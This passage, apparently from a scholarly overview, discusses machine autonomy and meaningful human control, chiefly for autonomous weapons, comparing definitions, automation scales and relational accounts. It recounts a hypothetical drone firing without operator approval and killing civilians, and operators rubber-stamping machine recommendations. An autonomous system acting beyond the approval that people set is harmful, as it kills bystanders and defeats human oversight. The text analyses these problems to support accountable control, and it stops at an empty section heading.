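# Machine autonomy and meaningful human control in sociotechnical systems

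## Background: machines, organisations and the call for human control

Engineers, lawyers and soldiers call a machine autonomous, roughly, when it works towards a goal without human input at the time. Meaningful human control is enough control for people to be morally responsible for what the machine does. Merely being present or pressing a button is not enough. Neither term has a settled definition. Some writers treat autonomy as a property of the machine, like its speed or range, while others find it in the relations among people, machines and organisations. The choice between these views affects what people would have to do to stay in control.

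The disagreement becomes practical when a machine causes harm that no person decided on at that moment. People then have to determine whether the machine was acting autonomously and whether anyone was in control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a 2016 crash in which a driver died because the software of a car running in autonomous mode had classified a large white truck as a piece of the sky. Nobody chose the collision, but people had designed the system and put it on the road, and a person had been sitting at the wheel.

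Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, describes an invented military case for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. An armed drone detects enemy forces driving a vehicle through a remote area. Its software predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and the operator is asked to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left and no answer from the operator, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is wrong to start by asking about the operator, as most people would, because a campaign planner had already brought the drone into that area and authorised it to strike in remote places, and developers had earlier built a weapon that could fire without waiting for an answer.

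### The basic terms

Automation is the use of a machine to do something that a person did or could do. A simple example is a thermostat, which switches the heating on and off so that nobody has to. The drone in Trabucco's story is harder to separate from its surroundings because it works only with an operator, a planner, rules about where it may strike and the organisation that built it. Together with the drone, these form a sociotechnical system, meaning a set of people, machines, rules and organisations that jointly produce an outcome none of them produces alone.

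Anyone who judges such a system has to choose a system boundary, that is, which people, machines and organisations to count as parts of it. If the boundary includes only the drone and its operator, the verdict will probably be that the operator was too slow, or that fifteen seconds was never enough. If it also includes the planner and the developers, the same facts show several earlier points at which somebody could have prevented the strike.

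Writers disagree about where automation ends and autonomy begins. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whose definitions appear in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), draws the line by the machine's surroundings. An automatic robot carries out a fixed sequence in a structured setting, such as painting cars in a factory. An autonomous robot also runs on a program, but it operates in open, unstructured places and adjusts its movements to what its sensors detect. The media scholar Thomas Christian Bächle, in *The age of machine autonomy?*, reports a different division, common in engineering, based on how the behaviour is produced. An automatic system reacts to a threshold value, an automated system follows detailed rules that people wrote in advance, and an autonomous system finds patterns in unfamiliar data and adapts to situations its programmers did not work out step by step.

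The usual definition for weapons is much broader. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both define an autonomous weapon system, in substance, as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that "without human intervention" means that sensor information triggers the use of force when heat, movement, weight or another signal matches a generalised target profile. The person who activated the weapon does not choose the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike. The definition does not require learning or artificial intelligence of any kind, so the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Under the engineers' division that Bächle reports, a mine that explodes under a certain weight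 is merely automatic, so people can disagree about whether a weapon is autonomous even when they agree on all the facts about it.

The ICRC's definition also covers only autonomy in a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and engaging targets. A missile is not an autonomous weapon system merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that somebody has already defined.

Writers on human control of machines usually describe it in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot proceed until that person acts, and on the loop when the person watches and can override it. When no person can intervene after activation, people are out of the loop. (Usage varies a little. Bächle notes that people mostly still monitor the systems called "out of the loop".) These labels describe a person's position but not how well that person can judge. The operator of Iron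 Dome, an Israeli missile-defence system, is in the loop but must decide almost instantly whether to give the command to fire. Human Rights Watch cites the military writer Peter W. Singer, who says that operators of C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, have half a second to override it and that few are willing to challenge it. For this reason, Human Rights Watch treats a supervised weapon as fully autonomous when the supervision is too limited to make a practical difference.

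Being in or on the loop is a form of contemporaneous control, which means human input or supervision while the machine is operating. Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, contrasts it with limits that people set beforehand. A commander may set where a weapon can operate, how long it stays active and what kinds of object it may attack, and then be unable to recall it. One of the main disputes is whether that commander still has control.

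A responsibility gap arises when no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm. Human Rights Watch considered whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself could be blamed for an unlawful killing, and found all four options unsatisfactory.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Calls for human control over weapons predate the phrase "meaningful human control". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites a warning about the loss of human control in a statement by experts who met in Berlin in 2010, and the words "human control" in a US defence directive of November 2012. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in the same month as the directive. Article 36, a small British organisation named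 after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, added the word "meaningful" in a paper published in April 2013, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London.

A dispute with the British government prompted the call for human control. A defence minister had told the House of Lords in March that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But the Ministry of Defence's own 2011 doctrine described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and said that letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". It added that this would be entirely legal, provided that the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

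Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that the minister's promise was too easy to keep. Even a fully autonomous weapon is expected to have a person set the parameters for its mission, so on a generous reading every weapon is already under human control. The paper therefore called for "meaningful" human control and listed minimum requirements for it. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a given object has been suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

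Article 36 asked for this control over individual attacks. One attack might include several target objects, but control would stop being meaningful if a weapon went on to make further attacks that each needed fresh thought about target and context. The group knew that ship-mounted anti-missile guns, an obvious counterexample, were already firing on sensor readings alone. Their defenders argued that an operator can use such a weapon lawfully if they understand the sensor and control where and for how long it is switched on. Article 36 did not refute this argument, but complained that British doctrine did not say how tight those limits had to be.

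Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats in Geneva, later reduced the reasoning to two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. Wood credits Richard Moyes with coining the phrase "meaningful human control".

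It caught on quickly, at some cost in precision. Many states welcomed the idea at a UN meeting of experts in May 2014, but speakers had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", and UNIDIR had to ask what people were supposed to control: the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. "Control" was no clearer. For some it meant that an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision; for others, a reliable and predictable design could be enough, with nobody in the loop for each attack. UNIDIR was fairly relaxed about this. The laws of war also forbid "unnecessary suffering" without defining it, and a vague phrase that every delegation can understand has its uses at the start of a negotiation. The vagueness is harder to excuse in a rule that engineers must build to. (The UN group now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which is hardly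 more exact.)

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took up that difficulty in 2018. They complained that policy-makers and designers had a principle but no detailed theory of what it meant. Their own theory, intended for self-driving cars as well as weapons, sets two conditions. Tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, and tracing requires that a responsible person can be found behind it. Wood finds the phrase "meaningful human control" now used in medicine, in work on driverless vehicles and in research on artificial intelligence generally. Aviation met the underlying problem earlier, mostly under other names, because airline pilots have supervised autopilots for decades.

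The phrase needs adjustment before it can be applied to these fields. A weapon's user intends to apply force and can at least try to consider one attack at a time, whereas a car continuously makes small corrections to its steering and speed, and everybody involved wants to avoid a crash. Driving has no obvious counterpart to the individual attack, so UNIDIR's question about the object of control is harder to answer.

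### Two linked disputes

One dispute is about what it means to call a machine autonomous, and the other is about what people must know, do or arrange to keep meaningful control over it. If autonomy is a property of the machine, as the engineers' scales of "levels of autonomy" suggest, then more autonomy seems to mean less human control, because people no longer do what the machine does by itself. If autonomy lies in the machine's relations with people, autonomy and control may rise together. On this view, a machine can work alone for an hour only because people have tested it, cleared the area, set its limits and arranged for somebody to answer for the result, so better arrangements could increase both the machine's freedom of action and people's control.

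Bächle names the two broad readings of autonomy, while admitting that the division simplifies. The essentialist understanding, as he calls it, ties autonomy to the human being, above all to "the rational and free subject" who makes informed decisions and exercises free will. Discussions of this kind tend to conclude that machines cannot be autonomous because they have no free will, or to worry that machines are taking over what used to belong to people. An engineer can rate a drone's autonomy without believing anything about free will, but still locates autonomy inside a single entity, and to that extent the two approaches are alike.

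On the relational understanding, autonomy is, in Bächle's words, "an effect of relations that enable autonomous processes", so no subject or machine is autonomous by itself. He applies this first to people, who depend on language, on their bodies and on laws that restrict everyone's freedom in order to protect it. Since nothing is wholly self-sufficient or free from outside direction, "autonomous system" is, strictly speaking, a misnomer, and autonomy is "enacted in these human/machine systems, not a property". He reads the loop terms in the same way, as descriptions of what people can still do to a machine, although people often take them as a measure of how autonomous it is.

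Bächle and Bareis (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, go further and call the meanings of both "autonomous" and "meaningful human control" "constructed and constructive rather than descriptive". Definitions have effects whether or not one accepts this general claim. According to the book's opening chapter, *Hedging a Hybrid Space of Fact and Fiction*, the Chinese delegation to the UN talks held in 2018 that a weapon is autonomous only if nobody can terminate it once it has started. A state that adopted this definition could support a ban on autonomous weapons and still build any weapon that a person can switch off.

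The two disputes are less closely linked than they first appear. Autonomy and control conflict only if control means contemporaneous control, and one can reject that assumption without a theory of relations. Wood rejects it, arguing that limits set in advance can keep a weapon under meaningful human control even when nobody can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise hold that higher levels of autonomy "can and should be combined with human control and responsibility".

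A relational view does not guarantee human control either. *Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages* attributes autonomy to combinations of people and machines, and rejects the view that they are separate parties with one in charge of the other. It examines the Future Combat Air System, a planned European network of crewed aircraft, drones and software that would recommend targets. Checking each recommendation would remove most of the speed the military wants from the system, but operators who skipped the checks would have to trust it. The article concludes that real control over such a system does not seem feasible even at the slower pace. It leaves open how anyone could assign responsibility to people who are inseparable from the network in which they act.

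## Autonomy as a property of the machine

If autonomy is a property of machines, an engineer should be able to determine how autonomous a machine is by examining and testing it. That would help anyone who has to draft a treaty, approve a car or buy a drone. One difficulty is that engineering took the word from moral and political philosophy, where it meant something that no car or drone has, and people who apply it to machines often carry over the older meaning.

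### Personal and operational autonomy

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law". Kant applied it to the will of a rational person, which gives the moral law to itself instead of taking it from a ruler, a god or its own appetites. Chiodo (2021), in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, asks how Kant's word for something essentially human could come to describe technologies. A delivery robot also follows rules, but its designers wrote them or built the process that trained it. In Kant's terms, this is heteronomy, or rule by a law that comes from elsewhere.

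Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, draws the same contrast without Kant's theory of the will, using the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that people are responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. The process that produced the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, so that the person can recognise moral and practical reasons and act on them. The process must also be the person's own, meaning that they understand how their actions come about and accept responsibility for them. Battaglia adds that people have this ability only among other people, who can demand reasons from them and blame them. Operational autonomy, by contrast, is just a system's capacity to function independently.

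Wheeler's account in *Autonomy* makes the gap look smaller. On this account, self-government is self-control, which does not require control over every outside influence. A good footballer, for example, allows for the wind when taking a free kick. Wheeler takes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden three ways in which a machine can have more or less control of itself. First, its behaviour may depend more on its own experience than on its initial programming. Second, its behaviour may emerge from the interaction of simple parts without a central program, as when simulated birds that each follow three local rules form a flock. Third, it may be able to inspect and revise its own ways of working. Wheeler thinks full autonomy also requires the ability to form a plan for one's own life and revise it in the light of experience, but that mechanisms might in principle provide this ability too.

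Battaglia argues that a machine, however advanced, takes on no commitments and cannot answer for what it does. A current language model can give reasons for an answer and change the answer when somebody objects, so Battaglia's case rests on the claim that doing this does not commit the model to anything. That is a claim about what commitment is, and performance tests will not settle it. Whether Battaglia is right hardly matters for the cars and weapons now in use. Wheeler calls them autonomous only in a "milder sense", meaning that people have ceded a significant degree of control to them in some domain.

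Confusing the two senses can lead to opposite mistakes. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the word "autonomous" suggests that the car made a choice and might be responsible for the death. Wheeler argues that such a car is not a blameworthy agent, which leaves the company, the engineers and any safety driver as the candidates for blame. But someone who reserves the word for beings with free will can conclude that no autonomous weapons exist and that there is nothing to regulate. Battaglia also worries that if autonomy comes to mean only working independently, people may forget that a person's autonomy includes being answerable to others.

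Battaglia also thinks that the distinction supports, at least in principle, the view that it is wrong to give machines authority over life and death, however good they become. The distinction does show that a machine cannot take over anyone's responsibility, but this alone does not make using the machine wrong, since a rifle cannot answer for a death either. That conclusion needs a further premise, for example that only a being who can answer for a killing may decide, at the time, who dies.

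### Scales of autonomy

Engineers mostly asked instead how much of a job the machine does. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles remotely and set out a ten-level scale of automation, which many later scales follow. In the scale's usual short form, the person decides and does everything at level one. At level two the computer offers a full set of options, at three it narrows them to a few, and at four it recommends one. At five it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at six it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level seven the computer acts without waiting for approval or a veto. It always informs the person afterwards at seven, only on request at eight, and only if its own program calls for it at nine. At ten it does everything and ignores the person.

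The scale is useful, but it combines several different measures. Levels two to four are about advice, five and six are about permission, and seven to nine differ only in what the computer reports after it has acted. A machine that always reports therefore ranks below one that reports on request, even if both have done the same work unaided.

Sheridan later helped to fix part of this. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A missile-defence battery may detect rockets and calculate where they will land without human help but still need a person's command to fire, which makes it highly automated in the first two functions and much less so in the last. They also warned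 that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing it, and can give the operator new work. An operator who used to search the sky now has to judge a recommendation, which may be harder to do well.

The division into functions also matters in law. Hayir, in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy*, points out that a system that is autonomous only in refuelling can hardly count as autonomous overall, and that the difficulty of complying with the laws of war varies with how autonomy is used. The ICRC's focus on critical functions follows this reasoning, but Hayir finds the word "critical" too vague unless someone specifies which functions matter to those laws.

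Noel Sharkey adapted the engineers' levels to weapons. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, lists five, in order of decreasing human control, and gives a verdict on each:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. This is the ideal, provided that the person knows the situation in the target area, has time to think and can quickly call the attack off.
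2. A program offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them. This could be acceptable if the person really deliberates. A ranked list is risky because people tend to accept whatever is at the top.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack. Sharkey rejects this because people come to trust the program and stop looking for contrary evidence.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it. Sharkey rejects this too, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, which undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians.
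5. A program selects a target and starts the attack with no human involvement. Sharkey finds this unacceptable, since the weapon is autonomous in its critical functions.

The verdicts rest on a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, invent intentions, favour whatever a computer suggests and ignore missing evidence. In one of Sharkey's examples, a man firing a rifle looks like a hostile target until somebody looks longer and sees that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. The verdict on level three also rests on an experiment in which the engineer M. L. Cummings studied an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. She found that when the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate.

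That experiment is good evidence that a required approval can be nearly worthless. It is weaker evidence for rejecting level three altogether, because it concerned a single interface, and operators with more time or better information might do better. Sharkey's verdict on level two already depends on time and attention. It is hard to see why the same conditions could never make level three acceptable, and if they could, we would learn little from the level alone.

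Sharkey's levels also give only a limited description of the weapon itself. The same program on the same drone could select the same target at levels three, four and five, which differ only in what a person must or may do before the drone fires. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a slightly modified version in which the person at level four supervises the weapon and can override it, with no mention of a time limit. This puts a supervisor who has two minutes at the same level as one who has half a second, although only the first has time to think.

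### More than one dimension

Adding levels will not help if the word "autonomy" covers several different properties. *The autonomy of technological systems and responsibilities for their use* (Sartor and Omicini, 2016) begins with three concepts of autonomy from the technical literature. For the roboticist George Bekey and others, a system is autonomous if it can carry on with a task for an extended time without outside control. For Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, it is autonomous if it can learn enough to make up for gaps and errors in its initial knowledge. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone focus on the system's internal workings. In their view, an autonomous system interprets stimuli rather than merely reacting to them, and its behaviour also depends on its own internal states and standards.

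Sartor and Omicini turn these into three dimensions: independence, cognitive skills and cognitive architecture. Under architecture they distinguish adaptiveness, teleology (roughly, whether the system works towards goals) and multi-level autonomy, which concerns systems whose parts may themselves be autonomous. They call the three dimensions "orthogonal" because a system can rank high on one and low on another, so which of two systems is more autonomous can depend on the dimension used to compare them. A landmine is highly independent, since it may lie in the ground unattended for years, but it has almost no cognitive skills. A targeting program that recognises vehicles in bad light, predicts their routes and then waits for permission has considerable cognitive skills but little independence.

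*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) makes a related objection to single scales. It was prompted by a Defense Science Board report that had itself opposed levels of autonomy. The first myth it lists is that autonomy has only one dimension. Autonomy has at least two: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control.

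A drone that inspects power lines might be able to hold its position in gusty wind, avoid the pylons, and land on a charging station when its battery is low, all for weeks without a technician. If its operators have set it to wait for a person's approval before it moves to the next stretch of line, it is highly self-sufficient but hardly self-directed. Sheridan and Verplank's scale would put it at level five, which does not reflect how little looking after it needs. If the operators removed the approval rule, the drone would rise several levels without becoming any more capable. A cheaper drone that could not detect a low battery would rank just as high if given the same freedom, even though it could lose power and fall on someone.

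Much of the supposed conflict between autonomy and human control comes from confusing self-sufficiency with self-directedness. Better batteries and better obstacle avoidance make the drone more self-sufficient without taking any decisions away from its operators. Only greater self-directedness takes decisions away from them, and in this case the operators increased it themselves by changing a setting. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore want designers to balance the two dimensions in any system in which people and machines work together. The concern is with machines that people leave to act on their own before the machines can manage without help.

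### Four definitions and six hard cases

A law must specify which weapons it covers, so it cannot rely on a scale of autonomy alone. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026), sorts the existing definitions into a "standard view" and a "demanding view", finds fault with both and offers a replacement.

The US Department of Defense and the ICRC share the standard, broad definition of an autonomous weapon, which is based on what the weapon can do once activated. The UN group's recent description of lethal systems largely follows it. The US definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and could override. Autonomous weapons are not new under this definition, and Heller (2023) counts recent offensive uses in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and by both sides in Ukraine.

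Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft described an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. A 2022 document replaced this definition with a somewhat less strict one.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard published the most elaborate of the demanding definitions in 2022. They define an autonomous weapon system as an artificial agent that can, at a minimum, change its own internal states to reach a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention. It "may also" be able to change its transition rules, the rules that take it from one state to the next. It must be deployed to exert kinetic (physical) force on a person or an object, and it must be able to identify,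 select or attack the target by itself. Under their definition, people may be in, on or out of the loop.

Lundgren and Wood give two base definitions. An autonomous system is a machine-based system that, once activated and if functioning properly, can identify and pursue processes that serve a broader goal set by the person who deploys it, and can do so "without contemporaneous human input". An autonomous weapon system is a machine-based weapon system that can, under the same conditions, identify, select and engage targets.

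Applied word for word to six awkward cases, the definitions give these results:

| Case | US and ICRC | Britain, 2017 | Taddeo and Blanchard | Lundgren and Wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Missile interceptor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bat bomb | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Human soldier | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Broken drone | No | No | No | Yes |
| Propaganda chatbot | Perhaps | Doubtful | No | Perhaps |

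The broad definition covers both landmines and missile interceptors, but states can agree on it and still regulate the two differently. Critics usually cite these weapons to argue that the definition is too broad. Most states have renounced anti-personnel mines, while few people object to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, so a single rule for both would be either too strict for the gun or too lax for the mine. Lundgren and Wood share this objection and think the broad definition is useful only for very general norms, though their own proposal also combines a shared definition with different rules for different weapons.

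The broad definition relies heavily on an unstated assumption that the thing in question is a machine. During the Second World War, American researchers looked into attaching incendiary devices to bats and releasing them over Japan. Read literally, the definition covers a bat that settles in a building, because the bat has selected a target without further intervention by an operator. It also covers a soldier who opens fire, although no diplomat has ever meant to include soldiers. Military planners who describe their forces as a "system of systems" can hardly deny that a soldier is part of a system. Soldiers also do strikingly well on the British test, since armies train them to understand a superior's intent.

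Lundgren and Wood's requirement that a system be "machine-based" excludes soldiers. It less clearly excludes a bat with a firebomb attached, which is partly a machine. They chose "machine-based" over "machine" to include systems with some biological parts. The bat is presumably excluded because the animal does the selecting, but their definition does not specify which part of the system must select.

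On a strict reading of "can", a treaty on autonomous weapons would not apply to a drone with a burnt-out targeting sensor until somebody repaired it, because the drone cannot select a target. The phrase "if properly functioning" fixes this by making the definition depend on what the designers intended. But it also excludes a weapon that should wait for approval and instead fires at a target of its own choosing because of a software fault, even though this is exactly what people fear from autonomous weapons. It may be right to classify such a case as an accident rather than as the act of an autonomous weapon, but a regulator would then have to cover it under another rule.

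Lundgren and Wood describe a chatbot that picks out people online and, without further instruction, sends each of them messages written to influence them. The chatbot could be said to select and engage targets, but they consider it clearly unhelpful to classify it with a missile-armed drone. Taddeo and Blanchard's requirement of kinetic force excludes the chatbot, but Lundgren and Wood reject that requirement because it also excludes jamming and cyberattacks, which modern armies rely on. Their own base definition leaves the case undecided because the answer depends on whether the chatbot is a weapon, a term they do not define.

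### Tests for a definition and parts to add to it

A definition's purpose determines whether any of these verdicts counts against it. Lundgren and Wood give the example of a yellow Labrador, which a geneticist needs to define by its place in the animal kingdom and the genes behind its coat, but a hunter needs to define as a dog for retrieving shot birds. Because weapons are artefacts, with no natural boundary to discover, Lundgren and Wood mostly prefer a useful definition to one that captures an essence.

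They set six tests for a base definition. It should be as accurate as possible, broadly useful, and acceptable to scientists and laypeople. It should not prejudge later debates. It should be neutral about time, so that nobody words it to exclude every existing weapon, and neutral about use, so that it does not tie the weapons to one kind of target or task.

The old British definition, which required an autonomous weapon to understand intent, has aged badly. No weapon could do this in 2017, so a promise not to have such weapons did not restrict Britain. Software agents can now take a loosely worded goal and work out the steps. To say whether any weapon now meets the definition, the defence ministry would have to decide what "understanding" means, which is difficult.

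Lundgren and Wood raise many objections to Taddeo and Blanchard's definition of autonomous weapons, and their quality is uneven. One good objection is that the definition depends on the purpose of deployment. An armed drone would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its commanders sent it out only to look around, and would become one again in mid-flight if they switched it to strike mode. A self-driving car that insurgents used to ram a gate would count as an autonomous weapon during the attack, though it seems better to say that they used a car as a weapon. Lundgren and Wood's objection to the word "agent" is weaker. They hold that an agent must be able to take responsibility for genuine choices, which would limit the category to machines that exist only in science fiction. But computer scientists routinely call a program an agent if it senses its surroundings and acts on them, and an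 interceptor qualifies in that sense.

Lundgren and Wood's main objection to Taddeo and Blanchard's definition is that it is not neutral. States must review new weapons for compliance with the law, and a weapon that can change its own transition rules in the field would be very unlikely to pass the necessary tests. If all autonomous weapons could do this, they would all be illegal by definition and there would be nothing left to debate. But Taddeo and Blanchard make this ability optional. They require a change of internal state, such as a thermostat switching from "off" to "on". The legal objection therefore applies to only some of the weapons they define. It is stronger against their later articles, which, according to Lundgren and Wood, use the definition to support criticisms that assume continuous learning.

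Lundgren and Wood propose a modular definition instead of a single complete one. A drafter starts with the base definition and adds modules as the purpose requires. The four main modules specify the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, whether the designers meant the weapon to be lethal, and whether it is for use against people or objects. For the functions, they suggest the six stages of the military kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Six narrower modules cover movement and offensive or defensive use, swarming, kinetic or explosive effects, electronic warfare, cyberattack, and operations on people's beliefs.

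A ship's interceptor then counts as an anti-materiel weapon system that is fixed to its platform, used for defence, and highly autonomous at every stage from finding a target to engaging it. A drone that tracks a truck an analyst has already identified is autonomous at only one stage, and Lundgren and Wood consider it much less troubling than a drone that finds the truck itself. A drafter who wants to regulate the chatbot adds the module on beliefs, and other drafters leave it out.

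This is a sensible way to write definitions, and it makes disagreements easier to locate, but it does not remove them. Lundgren and Wood's template contains the phrase "autonomy of level n", which brings back the scale that Bradshaw and colleagues objected to. Setting separate levels for separate functions answers part of that objection, but a drafter must still choose a scale, and nothing in the template distinguishes a self-sufficient weapon from a self-directed one. States would also argue over which modules belong in a treaty, much as they now argue over the definition. Lundgren and Wood seem to expect this, since they ask everyone involved to be open about the political aims they want a definition to serve.

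### Whether "without human input" describes the machine

All the operational definitions depend on the absence of human input. That absence seems to be a fact about people, who are not giving any input, so proponents of the property view may have already conceded the point to their opponents.

Understood as a capacity, operational autonomy is a property of the machine that engineers can test for, even though its definition refers to an operator. Similarly, a watch is waterproof if it can survive in water, and it remains waterproof in a drawer. A weapon that can select and engage targets without an operator keeps that ability while an operator is watching it, which is why the American definition includes supervised weapons.

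A machine's capacity to act without a person can be a misleading guide to who is in control. Two air-defence batteries might have the same sensors, missiles and targeting software. In one, a software lock prevents firing until an officer approves. The other has no lock, but its crew obey standing orders not to let it fire without an officer's approval. Every launch from either battery follows an officer's decision, but only the battery without the lock is an autonomous weapon system, because only that one can fire without the officer. The difference matters, since a commander can change an order more quickly than an engineer can rewrite and retest the software, and a tired crew may ignore an order. But we cannot use the definition to determine which launches people controlled.

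Selection causes a similar problem. Heller's examples from Ukraine include the Russian Lancet drone, which circles a preset area and then engages a preselected target without human intervention. If somebody preselected the target, it is unclear what was left for the drone to select. If a person tells a drone to hit one particular tank, the person has chosen the target, but if the instruction is to hit any tank in the valley, the drone chooses. When there is only one tank in the valley, both instructions lead to the same strike. How much the machine selects therefore depends on how much people specified and on what happens to be there, both of which are outside the machine.

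Lundgren and Wood's definitions also refer to people elsewhere. In them, a machine functions properly when it does what its designers intended, and an autonomous system pursues a goal that a human deployer has set. A strict defender of the property view could treat these intentions and goals as background conditions, like the temperature and pressure at which engineers rate an engine. But for a weapon, the background conditions include most of what a court or a commander would want to know.

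Umbrello (2021) argues in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* that an autonomous weapon on an air strike would not have "full" autonomy in the sense of self-determination, and that a pilot does not have it either. In a conventional air strike, planners choose the target, estimate the harm to civilians and recommend the munitions before the pilot takes off. An autonomous weapon on the same mission would work within the same plan. Two identical weapons could leave the same airfield, one to strike a single building and the other to search a whole district, and inspecting their hardware and targeting software would not reveal which was which.

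## Autonomy as a relation between people, machines and organisations

Viewing autonomy as a relation helps explain why two identical weapons can have very different freedom of action. On this view, "autonomous" is like "distant", which means little until we know what the thing is distant from.

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi brought this idea into research on software agents. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), he called autonomy a relational concept and analysed an agent's autonomy from its environment separately from its autonomy from other agents. In *Founding Autonomy* (2004), Castelfranchi and Falcone defined an agent as autonomous from others, or from its environment, with regard to a given resource and a given goal. Otherwise, it depends on them. A machine x is therefore autonomous from y with regard to z, where y is whoever or whatever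 the machine might depend on and z is what it might need y for.

### One drone and twelve answers

Suppose an army uses a drone to hunt radar vehicles. The commander orders it to patrol one valley between four and six in the morning. The drone plans its own route from maps that the army loads, and software on board picks out vehicles that match a stored profile, which only the manufacturer can update. A pilot at a distant base cannot steer the drone or point it at a target, but it will not fire until the pilot approves by radio. The enemy has a jammer that blocks radio and satellite signals. Whether the drone is autonomous depends on which y and which z we ask about:

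| Autonomous from | Route | Target | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot | Yes | Partly: the pilot can refuse a target but not choose one | No: it waits for approval |
| The commander | Within the valley | Within one class of vehicle | Within two hours |
| The manufacturer | Yes | No: it needs the company's profile | Yes |
| The enemy jammer | Yes: it can steer by camera | Yes: the software runs on board | No: the jammer can block the approval |

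"The drone is autonomous" is true for some of these cells and false for others, so nobody can check the claim until the speaker specifies which cell they mean. A single rating would also miss how the cells are connected. The enemy can delay the strike only because the drone needs the pilot's approval. Removing that step would make the drone autonomous from both the pilot and the jammer, so an army that mainly wants protection from jamming has a reason to give up the pilot's approval too.

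The z term can also be the goal itself. Castelfranchi separates executive autonomy, which is finding one's own way to a goal set by somebody else, from motivational autonomy, which is having goals of one's own. The drone has some executive autonomy but no motivational autonomy. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, describe research that falls between the two, in which researchers give a robot a very general aim, such as curiosity, and the robot discovers and chooses its own tasks. The aim still comes from people, but they cannot tell in advance what the robot will try to do.

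In *Heteronomous humans and autonomous agents*, Ekbia (2015) finds a tension in much of artificial intelligence (AI) between building systems that initiate actions on their own and keeping them simple enough for people to understand and control. Engineers can want both without contradiction if they specify whom the machine is autonomous from and in what respect. A machine can be autonomous from its user in the steps of a task but depend on the user for the goal and for stopping. This is still difficult in practice, because a user who does not follow the steps may not know when to stop the machine.

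### The weak thesis: autonomy needs a reference point

People who call autonomy relational may be making a weak, a moderate or a strong claim. The weak claim is that autonomy needs a reference point. To be autonomous is to be free of some dependence, and a dependence is always on something, for something. A machine can be free of one dependence and subject to another. So a statement that a machine is autonomous is incomplete unless the statement or its context specifies what the machine does not depend on, and for what.

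This is hard to deny, but a defender of the property view can accept it. A watch may be waterproof only to fifty metres, and that is still a fact about the watch. Engineers could test most cells of the table by jamming the drone or telling the pilot to stay silent. The standard definition of an autonomous weapon system already specifies both y, the operator after activation, and z, the critical functions. The drone is not an autonomous weapon under that definition until somebody removes the approval step.

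Omicini (2018), in the lecture slides *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, summarises Castelfranchi's view more strongly, writing that autonomy has no meaning for an agent in isolation. This goes too far if "in isolation" means with no other agents around, because Castelfranchi's own analysis includes autonomy from the environment. For example, a planetary rover that has lost radio contact can still depend more or less on the weather.

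### The middle thesis: autonomy depends on deployment

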